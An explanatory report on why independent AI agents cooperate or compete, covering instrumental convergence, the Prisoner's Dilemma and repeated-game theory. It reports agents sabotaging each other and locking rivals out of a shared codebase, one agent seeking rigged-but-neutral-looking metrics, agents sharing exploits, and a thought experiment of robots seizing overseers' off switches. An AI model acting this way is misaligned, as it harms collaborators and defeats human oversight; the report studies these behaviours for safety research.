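# Cooperation between independent AI systems: shared values or common subgoals?

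## What is the difference between cooperating for shared values and cooperating for a common subgoal?

AI systems increasingly work alongside each other. A language model hands parts of a job to other models, several agents share one computing cluster, and models review code that other models wrote. Sometimes one system helps another without being told to. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, set up such a case with five language models. One agent had filled a shared job queue with its own work and had just enough capacity to meet its deadline. A second agent then arrived and could not run anything. The first agent sometimes gave up places in the queue.

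The first agent may have done so because the second agent's success mattered to it, or because both wanted the same result and the second agent's jobs would help bring it about. Either would be cooperation from shared values. Or the first agent may have expected to gain, because the second might return the favour or produce something the first needed. That is cooperation for a subgoal, which looks the same in the job queue but lasts only as long as the first agent expects to gain.

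### Agents, goals and means

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve "agent" for the more autonomous, self-sufficient and goal-directed AI systems, but acknowledge that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. Agents are independent when each chooses its own actions, even if they all run on the same underlying model. An agent's goal is what its choices aim at, whether or not it has feelings.

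A final goal (or terminal goal) is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal (or subgoal) is something an agent wants because it expects it to help achieve a final goal. These terms come from the philosophy of human motivation. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who wants to go to Main Street because they want an espresso and believe the best one is there. If they stopped wanting the espresso, they would no longer want to go. *Instrumental convergence*, in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, uses the example of plane tickets. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but this doesn't show that passengers enjoy buying tickets.

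Agents with different final goals can share a subgoal. An AI that makes diamonds and an AI that makes paperclips (Arbital's examples) both need energy, so they might build a power line together without either caring about the other's product. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this thesis instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as resources and survival. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, an August 2026 blog post, applies the idea to groups: agents whose goals differ but do not conflict have reason to work together on any subgoal they share.

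A definition of cooperation has to leave the motive open, or it would decide in advance whether agents cooperate for shared values or for a common subgoal. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, does this by defining cooperation as actions or messages "oriented toward mutual benefit between two or more agents". Its examples include gifts of resources and proposals for joint attacks, so calling an act cooperative does not imply approval.

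### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Cooperation is most puzzling in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting (refusing to cooperate), yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The two-player version is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess. The payoffs below list the agent's own first.

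| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent scores more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The partner faces the same payoffs, so if each chooses the option that scores more, both defect and get 1 each. They would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

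The argument also applies to agents that aren't selfish in the everyday sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a group whose members rationally pursue any goals can fall into the same trap. Two agents raising money for different charities face it if each agent's payoff is the money it raises. Below, a "selfish" agent is one that counts only its own payoff, whatever that payoff measures.

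### What "shared values" can mean

In the plainest sense, two agents share values when they have the same final goal about the world. Hammond and colleagues require the agents to have identical preferences over outcomes. Two teammates who can only win a prize together meet this condition, but two rivals for a single prize do not, even though both would describe their goal as "I want to win".

Two agents that each want to keep running have the same type of goal, but this does not mean they share a value. If there is only enough power for one of them, the outcome that one ranks first is the outcome that the other ranks last. Similarly, Francis I of France is supposed to have said that he fully agreed with the Emperor Charles V because both of them wanted Milan, although each wanted it for himself. The two agents would share a value if both wanted agent A to survive, or if both wanted at least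 one of the two to survive and did not mind which.

Philosophers describe this difference with the terms agent-neutral and agent-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out Derek Parfit's version, in which an agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims and an agent-relative theory gives different agents different aims. Egoism applies to everyone but is agent-relative, because under it, I should pursue my welfare and you should pursue yours.

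A shared final goal removes the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents care only about their combined points, each does better by cooperating whatever the other does, because the total is 2 when neither cooperates, 5 when one does and 6 when both do. Agents with a common goal can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules for letting emergency vehicles pass (pull over to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

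"Shared values" can also mean concern for the partner. This concern is altruism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* defines as a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Cassel and colleagues use the term "welfare regard" for an AI system's disposition to consider how its actions might benefit or harm others "for their own sake, independently of their usefulness to others". Concern and a common goal can each exist without the other. Two agents that both want to preserve a forest may be indifferent to each other, and each would accept the other's shutdown if that helped the forest. An agent that cares about its partner may help with the partner's task even if it has no interest of its own in the task.

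Finally, an agent may value cooperation itself. The encyclopedia's entry on altruism describes a man who returns a borrowed book on time because he promised to, and who may not have thought about the lender's welfare. A desire to do one's duty is neither self-interested nor a desire for anyone else's good. An AI agent with this desire would honour an agreement even with a partner whose welfare it did not care about.

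Cooperation is terminal when an agent cooperates because it values the shared outcome, the partner's success or cooperation itself. An agent that would stop cooperating once it no longer served its other goals is cooperating instrumentally.

### A worked example

A weight *a* can represent how much an agent cares about its partner. The agent adds its partner's payoff, multiplied by *a*, to its own. It is selfish when *a* = 0, and it values a point for its partner as much as a point for itself when *a* = 1.

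If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* to this agent, where *a* is the weight it gives the partner's points, and defecting is worth 5, because the partner then gets nothing. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when *a* ≥ 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so the threshold is 1/4. An agent with a weight above 2/3 does better by cooperating whatever the partner does, and at exactly 2/3 it is indifferent if the partner cooperates. Each threshold is the number of points the agent gives up by cooperating divided by the number its partner gains, which is 2 divided by 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 divided by 4 if the partner defects.

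An agent with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 defects against a partner who cooperates and cooperates with one who defects, because a partner already doing well gains less from the agent's help. So an agent can care about its partner a lot and still exploit it.

Now suppose a selfish agent, with *a* = 0, meets the same partner repeatedly. The partner follows a fixed rule called GRIM, cooperating until the agent defects once and then defecting forever. Let *d* be the value the agent places on a point in the next round compared with a point in this one. A *d* of 1/2 may mean that the agent is impatient, or that a coin toss after each round decides whether the game continues. The two interpretations differ little mathematically, according to the encyclopedia's entry on the dilemma.

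Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting now brings 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, which sums to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). The agent does at least as well by cooperating when

3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, that is, when *d* ≥ 1/2.

At *d* = 1/2 both courses are worth 6, so an agent that values the next round at least half as much as the current one can cooperate indefinitely with a partner it cares nothing about.

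If the two agents each play exactly ten rounds with the same GRIM partner, and all rounds count equally, they behave identically until the last round. The selfish agent would score 14 by defecting from the start and 30 by cooperating throughout. Its best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when the partner can no longer punish it, for a total of 32. The agent that cares about its partner, with a weight of 0.7 on the partner's payoff, still cooperates in the tenth round because it values cooperating at 3 + 2.1 = 5.1 and defecting at 5.

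The example is this simple because the partner follows its rule without looking ahead. A partner that foresaw the final defection would have reason to defect one round earlier, and the theory of repeated games covers how far back this reasoning can extend.

### Would it go on cooperating?

The last round is one case of a more general question, which this report uses to define the difference: would the agent keep cooperating if cooperation stopped being useful to it? Its cooperation is instrumental if it would stop, and terminal if it would continue because of what it values. Those circumstances may never arise, so if an agent always benefits from cooperating, even a perfect record of cooperation may not show which kind it is.

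Cooperation for shared values can still depend on being useful. Two agents that both want to preserve a forest cooperate because doing so helps the forest, and they would stop if it no longer helped. Their cooperation is instrumental in the sense that matters here only if they would also stop when it brought no gain to their other goals, such as more computing time or their own survival, even though it still helped the forest.

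Whether an agent cooperates also depends on how much it gives up by doing so. An agent with a weight of 0.5 on its partner's payoff defects in the tenth round, even though it cares about its partner, because 3 + 1.5 is less than 5. If it lost only 1 point by cooperating and its partner still gained 3, it would cooperate. An observer therefore cannot infer from a last-round defection that the agent had no concern for its partner, only that any concern was too weak to outweigh the loss. Terminal cooperation can also involve no sacrifice. The encyclopedia's entry on altruism describes a man too ill to use his theatre ticket who telephones the box office so that someone else can have it. He acts purely for another person's benefit and gives up nothing.

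The definition also doesn't depend on where a motive came from. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, discussed in the encyclopedia's entry on empirical approaches, consider creatures that came to want others to do well because they had been rewarded for wanting it. They count such desires as altruistic, but only in a "non-classical" way, because their source is selfish. This matters for AI systems because their developers shape them with rewards. A system trained by reward to help may still value helping for its own sake.

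Some cooperation fits neither description:

- Imitation: language models learn from human writing and may repeat its helpful patterns without a goal behind them, much as *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes groups of agents that copy the outward form of a human society and lack its substance.
- Obedience: an agent may help because its instructions call for it, which is why *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests agents that have orders to maximise the group's revenue but neither gain nor lose anything themselves by sharing information.
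- Correlated choice: an agent that faces a copy of itself may reason that the copy will choose as it does, and cooperate to get 3 instead of 1, with no concern for the copy and no future rounds to protect.

Cassel and colleagues raise two further possibilities. An agent might have a general aversion to anything that resembles harm, or it might have a conception of self that includes the whole group. In the second case, the agent would see helping its peers as helping itself.

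Motives can also mix. A driver who slows down near playing children may be both concerned for them and afraid of prosecution, and the encyclopedia's entry on altruism counts the act as both altruistic and self-interested. In the game above, an agent may need both motives to cooperate. Such an agent might put a weight of 0.2 on its partner's payoff and value each round at 0.4 of the one before. In a single round it would defect, since cooperating is worth 3.6 to it and defecting 5. A wholly selfish agent with the same impatience would also defect against the GRIM partner, since cooperating forever is worth 5 to it and defecting about 5.7. With both motives, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5.8, so the agent cooperates. It would stop without the prospect of later rounds, so its cooperation is instrumental by the counterfactual definition, even though it would never have cooperated without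 some concern for its partner.

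## Do common subgoals lead agents to cooperate or to compete?

Two agents that need the same thing can help each other get it, or they can fight over it. The diamond maker and the paperclip maker both have reason to help build a power line. Once it is running, they become rivals even though their goals haven't changed, because every kilowatt that goes into diamonds is one the paperclip maker cannot use.

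### The instrumental convergence thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi needs hardware and electricity, and it will calculate fewer digits if someone switches it off.

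Bostrom combined this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On its own, orthogonality would make an unfamiliar AI very hard to predict. Instrumental convergence makes prediction a little easier, because an observer who doesn't know the system's final goal can still expect it to pursue whatever helps with most goals. Bostrom's examples are surviving, keeping its present goals, thinking better, improving its technology and gaining resources.

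Cooperation is not among these examples, and Arbital gives a reason to leave it out. A convergent subgoal has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. A paperclip maker that trades with others and respects their property may get more paperclips than if it did nothing, but fewer than if it took whatever it needed. An agent strong enough to take things would then have no reason to trade. So whether cooperation is a convergent subgoal depends on the agents' relative strength as well as their goals.

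### What the thesis can predict

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow (2024) points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be acting irrationally if it stopped to gather resources on the way.

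To see how much of the thesis still holds, he imagines an ideally rational AI with random desires. Each possible world is assigned a number for how well it satisfies those desires. Every world has the same expected number, numbers above and below the average are equally likely, and the numbers for different worlds are independent. In a one-off decision, this AI is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

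With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to have the highest expected utility. Suppose each world's utility is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An act's expected utility then has a standard deviation of σ√(Σ*p*²), where each *p* is the probability that the act leads to a particular world. This is σ for an act with one certain result and σ/2 for an act with four equally likely results, because good and bad results partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

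Gallow finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later, and towards keeping one's present desires, but none towards survival, resources or better technology as such. The bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

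Gallow's results depend heavily on the assumption that how much an agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes any other. An agent that likes diamonds will probably like most worlds with many diamonds in them, and a supply of energy makes all of those worlds easier to reach. Gallow's random desires rarely have such a pattern.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the independence assumption and finds some truth in the thesis. He equates power with the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including gambles between them. If one path leaves open every outcome that another does, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If the path widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it. Survival usually qualifies, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, which leaves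 the world much as its destruction would have. Gaining energy and computing power also qualifies, at least roughly.

Most real choices open some options and close others. For such cases, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses two kinds of power, which are easy to compare when there are ten possible outcomes:

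- A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely.
- A boost lets the agent make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

Whether the veto or the boost gives an agent more power depends on the agent's goals. An agent that values one disastrous outcome at 0 and every other outcome at 1 gets 1 from the veto and 11/12 from the boost. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and every other outcome at 0 gets 1/9 from the veto and 1/4 from the boost.

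The thesis predicts more when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, which nearly every agent would want because it could then bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney thinks convergence may tell us relatively little about what agents will do in a world where there are many of them and none can hope for such power. Other critics question the thesis's foundations. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024) disputes that the existing mathematical results support fears of catastrophe, and Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

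These disputes concern agents whose goals nobody knows. People who run AI agents, however, usually know what tasks they have assigned and can often see which subgoals those tasks share. For example, two coding agents on the same cluster both need computing time, regardless of which subgoals randomly chosen agents would share.

### Why larger groups share only general subgoals

*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* begins its argument for cooperation with two agents whose goals differ but do not conflict. They have reason to work together if some joint action would be useful to both and harder for either to do alone. As more agents join, the group can do more, but fewer subgoals are useful to every member, because each newcomer can only remove subgoals from the shared list. The remaining subgoals are useful for many different purposes, which makes them convergent. A large and varied group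 should therefore end up working on things like computing power, access rights and better communication.

In the original thesis, convergence becomes stronger as an agent becomes more rational and its goals more ambitious, but in a group it becomes stronger as the agents become more numerous and varied. It could therefore appear in a group whose individual agents are quite modest.

Suppose a specialised subgoal, such as getting a tool for one kind of file, is useful to any given agent with probability 0.3, and a general one, such as getting more computing time, with probability 0.95. If the agents' needs are independent, the probability that all n agents want the subgoal is 0.3ⁿ for the specialised one and 0.95ⁿ for the general one.

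| Number of agents | All want the specialised subgoal | All want the general subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.60 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.006 |

There are usually many specialised subgoals to choose from. With twenty of them, two agents have an 85% chance of sharing at least one, so they can easily find a common project close to their own work. The chance that ten agents all share at least one is about one in 8,500.

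With a hundred agents, even the general subgoal almost never has everyone's support, but it has 95 supporters on average, and the chance of at least 90 is about 99%. A large group is much more likely to produce a big coalition than a unanimous one. The specialised subgoal would have about 30 supporters, which is still enough for a sizeable project. If the payoff from joint work grows faster than the number of agents, as the post assumes, coalitions could form around both subgoals.

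The result also depends on how varied the agents are. If a hundred agents have the same needs, the probability that they all want the specialised subgoal is 0.3, the same as for a single agent. A group of agents with near-identical assignments could therefore unite behind quite a narrow subgoal.

Sharing a goal does not guarantee that any agent will work for it. Suppose a power line costs 6 to build and is worth 4 to each of two agents. Neither would build it alone, because the builder would lose 2, but each would gain 1 if they split the cost. If the line costs only 3, either agent could build it alone and gain 1, but would gain 4 if the other built it, so each has reason to wait. The same problem arises in a coalition of 95 agents when 90 are enough. Repeated dealings can give self-interested agents a reason to contribute.

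The post's author is cautious about the idea and expects some versions of it to be trivial and others false. One commenter proposed that agents that dislike where the group is heading could respond by coordinating to stop it. Another cited *Highlander*, in which immortals who each want the same prize for themselves fight until only one is left to claim it. The same commenter suggested that people may cooperate only because each of them can accomplish so little alone.

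### Resources that agents can share

A group can share some resources without leaving any member with less. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* gives the example of administrator credentials for a shared computer system, which still work for the first agent after it passes them to a second. Money has to be split, and economists call such goods rival because one person's use leaves less for everyone else. The post suggests that coalitions will find freely shareable resources more attractive. Exploits can also be shared freely, and in the July 2026 incident agents used ones that other agents had posted on a message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

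Whether a resource causes conflict also depends on how much of it there is. If two agents share ten processors and each needs four, they can ignore each other. If each needs six, they are two processors short. If they could add five more by working together, which neither could do alone, cooperation would end the conflict. If they could add only one, they would still have reason to cooperate, but they would remain one processor short and still be in conflict over how to divide the eleven.

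This assumes that each agent's needs have a limit. An agent with one file to process can stop when it has finished, but an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible can always use another processor. For agents with open-ended goals, almost any divisible resource eventually becomes scarce.

Power over other agents can also be shareable or rival. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who all prefer mushrooms and green peppers but would each go along with any other suggestion. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's power. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could get their way only if the others could not prevent it.

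*Toy model: convergent instrumental goals*, a blog post, applies this to a world of robots that push boxes. One robot gets a reward for every box it pushes onto a marked square, another has the opposite goal, and a third wants exactly one box there. Two weaker agents hold remote controls, one that can switch off any robot and one that can change a robot's goals. The post argues that all three robots would want to get rid of the weaker agents and take their controls, if only to protect themselves. A fourth robot, whose goal is to keep the weaker agents safe, would sacrifice one of them to protect the other. This thought experiment shows how agents with opposite final goals can share a subgoal that would set them against each other. The robots might take the off switch together, but whichever one held it could then switch off the rest.

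Rivalry can also waste the resource that agents are competing for. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests, 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

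### Two agents in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) used simulations to test whether agents with unrelated goals value the same situations. The simulations took place in gridworlds, boards of cells on which an agent can move one cell at a time or stay put. Agent H stood for a human and agent A for a powerful AI that learns much faster.

They measured the instrumental value of a position by how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over many random goals:

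power = ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × average of (*V* − *R*)

Here *V* is the total reward the agent can expect from that position onwards, *R* is the reward for the position itself, and *d* is again the weight on the next step. Subtracting *R* prevents a high reward at the starting position from raising the agent's power. The factor in front scales the result so that an agent that collected one point at every later step would have a power of 1.

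For each random goal, H first learned the best way to move in a world where A was not yet pursuing any goal. Harris and Suo then froze H's behaviour and trained A to do as well as it could against H. They calculated each agent's power for every combination of positions, then the correlation between the two agents' power. The correlation is positive if situations that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other, and negative if they tend to be bad for the other.

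On a 3×3 board, two agents, H and A, had a power correlation of 1 when their goals were identical. H had more power when A stood in the centre, because A had many options there and would use them to get what H wanted. When their goals were unrelated, the power correlation fell to about −0.5. The power correlation rose to zero only when the goals were somewhat similar, with a correlation of about 0.2 under the method Harris and Suo used to mix identical and unrelated goals.

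They then used a maze of 31 cells, where the agents always had unrelated goals. They varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could stand in the same cell.

| How far ahead the agents looked | Could share a cell | Could not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (*d* = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (*d* = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, but the ban on sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. It gave the short-sighted agents a shared interest in keeping apart, since each had fewer moves when the other stood next to it. Among far-sighted agents, it let A trap H. A had the most power when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was close enough to block the exit. Evidence of this option appeared quite suddenly, somewhere above *d* = 0.9, when A valued the future enough for the trap to be worthwhile.

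Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default", and expect such agents on average to compete. This is compatible with the argument from crowds, in which agents with different goals cooperate, because unrelated goals can still conflict. In the gridworlds, each agent's goal gave a random score to every combination of positions, so each agent cared where the other one stood. The small board has 81 combinations, and two agents with unrelated goals have the same favourite only one time in 81, so each would usually be working towards an arrangement that was not the other's favourite. The goals of the diamond maker and the paperclip maker do not conflict as long as there is enough energy for both, because neither cares how much the other produces.

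The design also allowed little cooperation. H could not respond to A, so it could not bargain, retaliate or offer anything in return. The correlations show which situations the agents would prefer, but agents that can make deals might behave differently in those situations.

### Three agents and one codebase

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents could respond to each other. The researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to translate a Python program, each into a different programming language. The program ran on a shared machine, and none of the copies knew about the others at the start. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model they tested.

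The agents had almost the same task, and all needed control over the program. But the program could not end up in three languages, so each agent could finish only if the others did not. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.

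Seeking control and protecting what they had are the kinds of subgoal the convergence thesis describes. Here, these common subgoals led the agents into conflict, even though they ran on the same underlying model. Each copy followed its own instruction, so the copies had the same type of goal but no shared final goal.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes of these conflicts into four kinds: force, a truce that all three agents accepted, passivity (all but one agent gave up), and no settlement. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then undid the lockout. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

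The agents' assignments conflicted just as much in the episodes that ended in a truce. They could still share an interest in ending the fight, since a program that three agents keep replacing is useless to everyone. Agents with conflicting goals can therefore have a common subgoal, although they may find it only after much damage. Anthropic suggests that it helps if a model considers what the other agents are trying to do and how they will react. General ability was not enough, because the more capable Mythos models were often also quick to lock the others out.

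In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest that the best-performing language would win. An agent that cared only about its own assignment would have had reason to take part, since a fair contest gave it a one-in-three chance of winning and an endless fight gave it none. The agent translating into Rust, one of the three languages, even looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers conceded, although keeping the agreement meant they could no longer complete their assignments. They may have valued keeping their word, but they may also have expected to lose a renewed fight or learned in training to back down.

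## When do self-interested agents cooperate?

An agent that cares only about its own assignment may still keep an agreement with a rival that shares none of its values, if it would lose more later by breaking the agreement than it would gain now. The rival may retaliate, other agents may hear about the breach and refuse to deal with the agent, or the rival may be able to read the agent's plans before either of them acts.

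### The threat of lasting punishment

The reasoning that made cooperation worthwhile with a GRIM partner covers any Prisoner's Dilemma. Let *T* be the payoff from defecting alone, *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff from mutual defection. Putting these letters in place of 5, 3 and 1 in the earlier comparison gives *R* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*) + *dP*, so cooperating is at least as good when

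*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The numerator is what the agent gains in the round when it first defects. The denominator is that gain plus what the agent loses in each later round. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the gain and the loss are both 2, which is why the threshold was 1/2.

If two agents play GRIM and are both patient enough, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The threat to defect forever is also credible, because if one agent defects in every round, the other does best by defecting too.

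Under GRIM, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. A milder strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. An agent that defects once against tit for tat and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and 0 over two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. It gains nothing if 3 + 3*d* ≥ 5, that is, if *d* is at least 2/3. The milder punishment therefore deters only more patient agents.

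People also cooperate more when a game is likely to last longer, according to experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette summarised in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), a study of language models. When the game was likely to end soon and the payoff for defecting was high, 70% to 90% of the strategies people used were closest to constant defection.

### The folk theorem

Lasting punishment can sustain many outcomes besides steady cooperation. According to the folk theorem, patient agents in an endlessly repeated game can reach any average payoffs that they could jointly produce, as long as each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always defects gets at least 1 per round, so each agent must average more than 1.

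In other games, punishing a defector can also hurt the punisher, so agents may prefer not to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the result still holds for two players when they can only make threats they would carry out. In their proof, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation. Larger groups may also have to reward the members who do the punishing.

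The theorem does not predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, and some of them are bad. Mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium however patient the agents are. In another, one agent cooperates in every round while its partner cooperates only in every second round, so the exploited agent averages 1.5 per round and its partner averages 4. The exploited agent still has reason to keep cooperating if its partner would respond to any defection by defecting forever, since the exploited agent would then get only 1 per round.

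Agents too impatient for steady cooperation can sometimes take turns, with one defecting alone in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. The agent whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, and so on. This is at least as good as getting 1 in every round when 5*d*/(1 + *d*) ≥ 1, which means *d* must be at least 1/4. Two selfish agents may therefore have several ways to cooperate and disagree about which to use.

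### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs to play it. The tournament had 14 entries and a program that chose its moves at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used here, and the highest total score won. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

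Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won Axelrod's tournament with an average of 504 points (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). It can never outscore its partner, since it defects only after its partner has. It won by scoring fairly well with almost everyone. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for never being the first to defect. He attributed tit for tat's success to its being nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy for a partner to understand.

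Axelrod then published his analysis and held a larger tournament with 63 programs, which were not given the length of each game. Tit for tat won again. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the surviving code and ran this tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%.

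Two studies found that tit for tat's lead in Axelrod's tournaments depended on the other entrants and on the rules. Rapoport and colleagues reanalysed the scores from the 1979 tournament, and Knight and colleagues reran the later one under different conditions.

| Conditions | Tit for tat's result |
|---|---|
| 1979 entries, in groups of five followed by a final | Won 11% of possible tournaments |
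| Only the eight nice entries from 1979 | Tied for last place |
| Later tournament, with a 1% chance of reversing each move | Fell below tenth place |
| Later entries plus 209 newer strategies | Fell below sixteenth place |

Tit for tat is especially vulnerable to mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. Meanwhile, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A more generous version that sometimes overlooks a defection can end this cycle. Stewart (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies did well in evolving populations, whereas earlier studies had found that strategies designed to extort a larger share did badly.

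Generosity also has risks. Among the 272 strategies, most of the leaders were trained by computer rather than designed by people. They cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents. Knight and colleagues conclude that successful strategies reciprocate but also adapt to how cooperative the other players are.

### Reputation among strangers

Two agents that will never meet again cannot punish each other, but other agents can do it for them. According to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this works only if agents can see enough of a stranger's past dealings and expect to play again, possibly with someone else.

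Suppose an agent meets a new partner in every round. If the agent has ever defected, each new partner has a probability *p* of finding out, and defects if it does. A partner that finds nothing cooperates. Once the agent has a bad record, it has no reason to cooperate again, so each later round brings it 1 with probability *p* and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4*p* on average. Keeping a clean record is at least as good when

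3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*(5 − 4*p*), that is, when *pd* ≥ 1/2.

An agent with a *d* of 0.9 will cooperate if partners find out at least 56% of the time, while one with a *d* of 0.5 will cooperate only if partners always find out.

A list of an agent's defections can mislead, because punishing a cheat also counts as a defection. To tell punishers from cheats, partners need to know whom the agent defected against, and perhaps how the other agent had behaved before. This information also helps them identify agents that cooperate with everyone and leave punishment to others, which Tewolde and colleagues call second-order free riders. They note that people seem to judge a stranger by simpler rules that consider only what the stranger did.

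### A known last round

Reputation and repeated play encourage cooperation only if agents can gain from it in later interactions. If both agents in a ten-round game are selfish and look ahead, both will defect in the last round, as the selfish agent did against GRIM. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate, and each scores 10 instead of 30.

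The argument requires each agent to know that the other is selfish and rational, to know that the other knows this, and so on without end. It also requires the same certainty about the number of rounds. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this shared certainty about the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) kept the number of rounds certain but made agent B slightly unsure that agent A is selfish. B thinks there is a small probability *q* that A can only play tit for tat.

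For example, suppose *q* is 10% and B expects a selfish A to defect in every round. If B always defects for *n* rounds, it gets *n* + 4 points from tit for tat and *n* from the selfish agent. If B cooperates until A defects, and defects from then on, it gets 3*n* from tit for tat and *n* − 1 from the selfish agent. Trying cooperation gives B a higher expected score if there are at least seven rounds, even though A is probably selfish.

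A selfish A can exploit B's hope by acting like tit for tat. Defecting while B is still cooperating gains A 2 points but reveals that A is selfish, and both then defect until the end. With the payoffs used here, the proof by Kreps and colleagues implies that a selfish A will play exactly like tit for tat while more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds remain, which is 62 rounds if *q* is 10% and 602 if *q* is 1%. These bounds are loose, so the imitation may last longer. The number of rounds in which either agent defects is also capped, however long the game, so in a long enough game the agents cooperate in almost every round.

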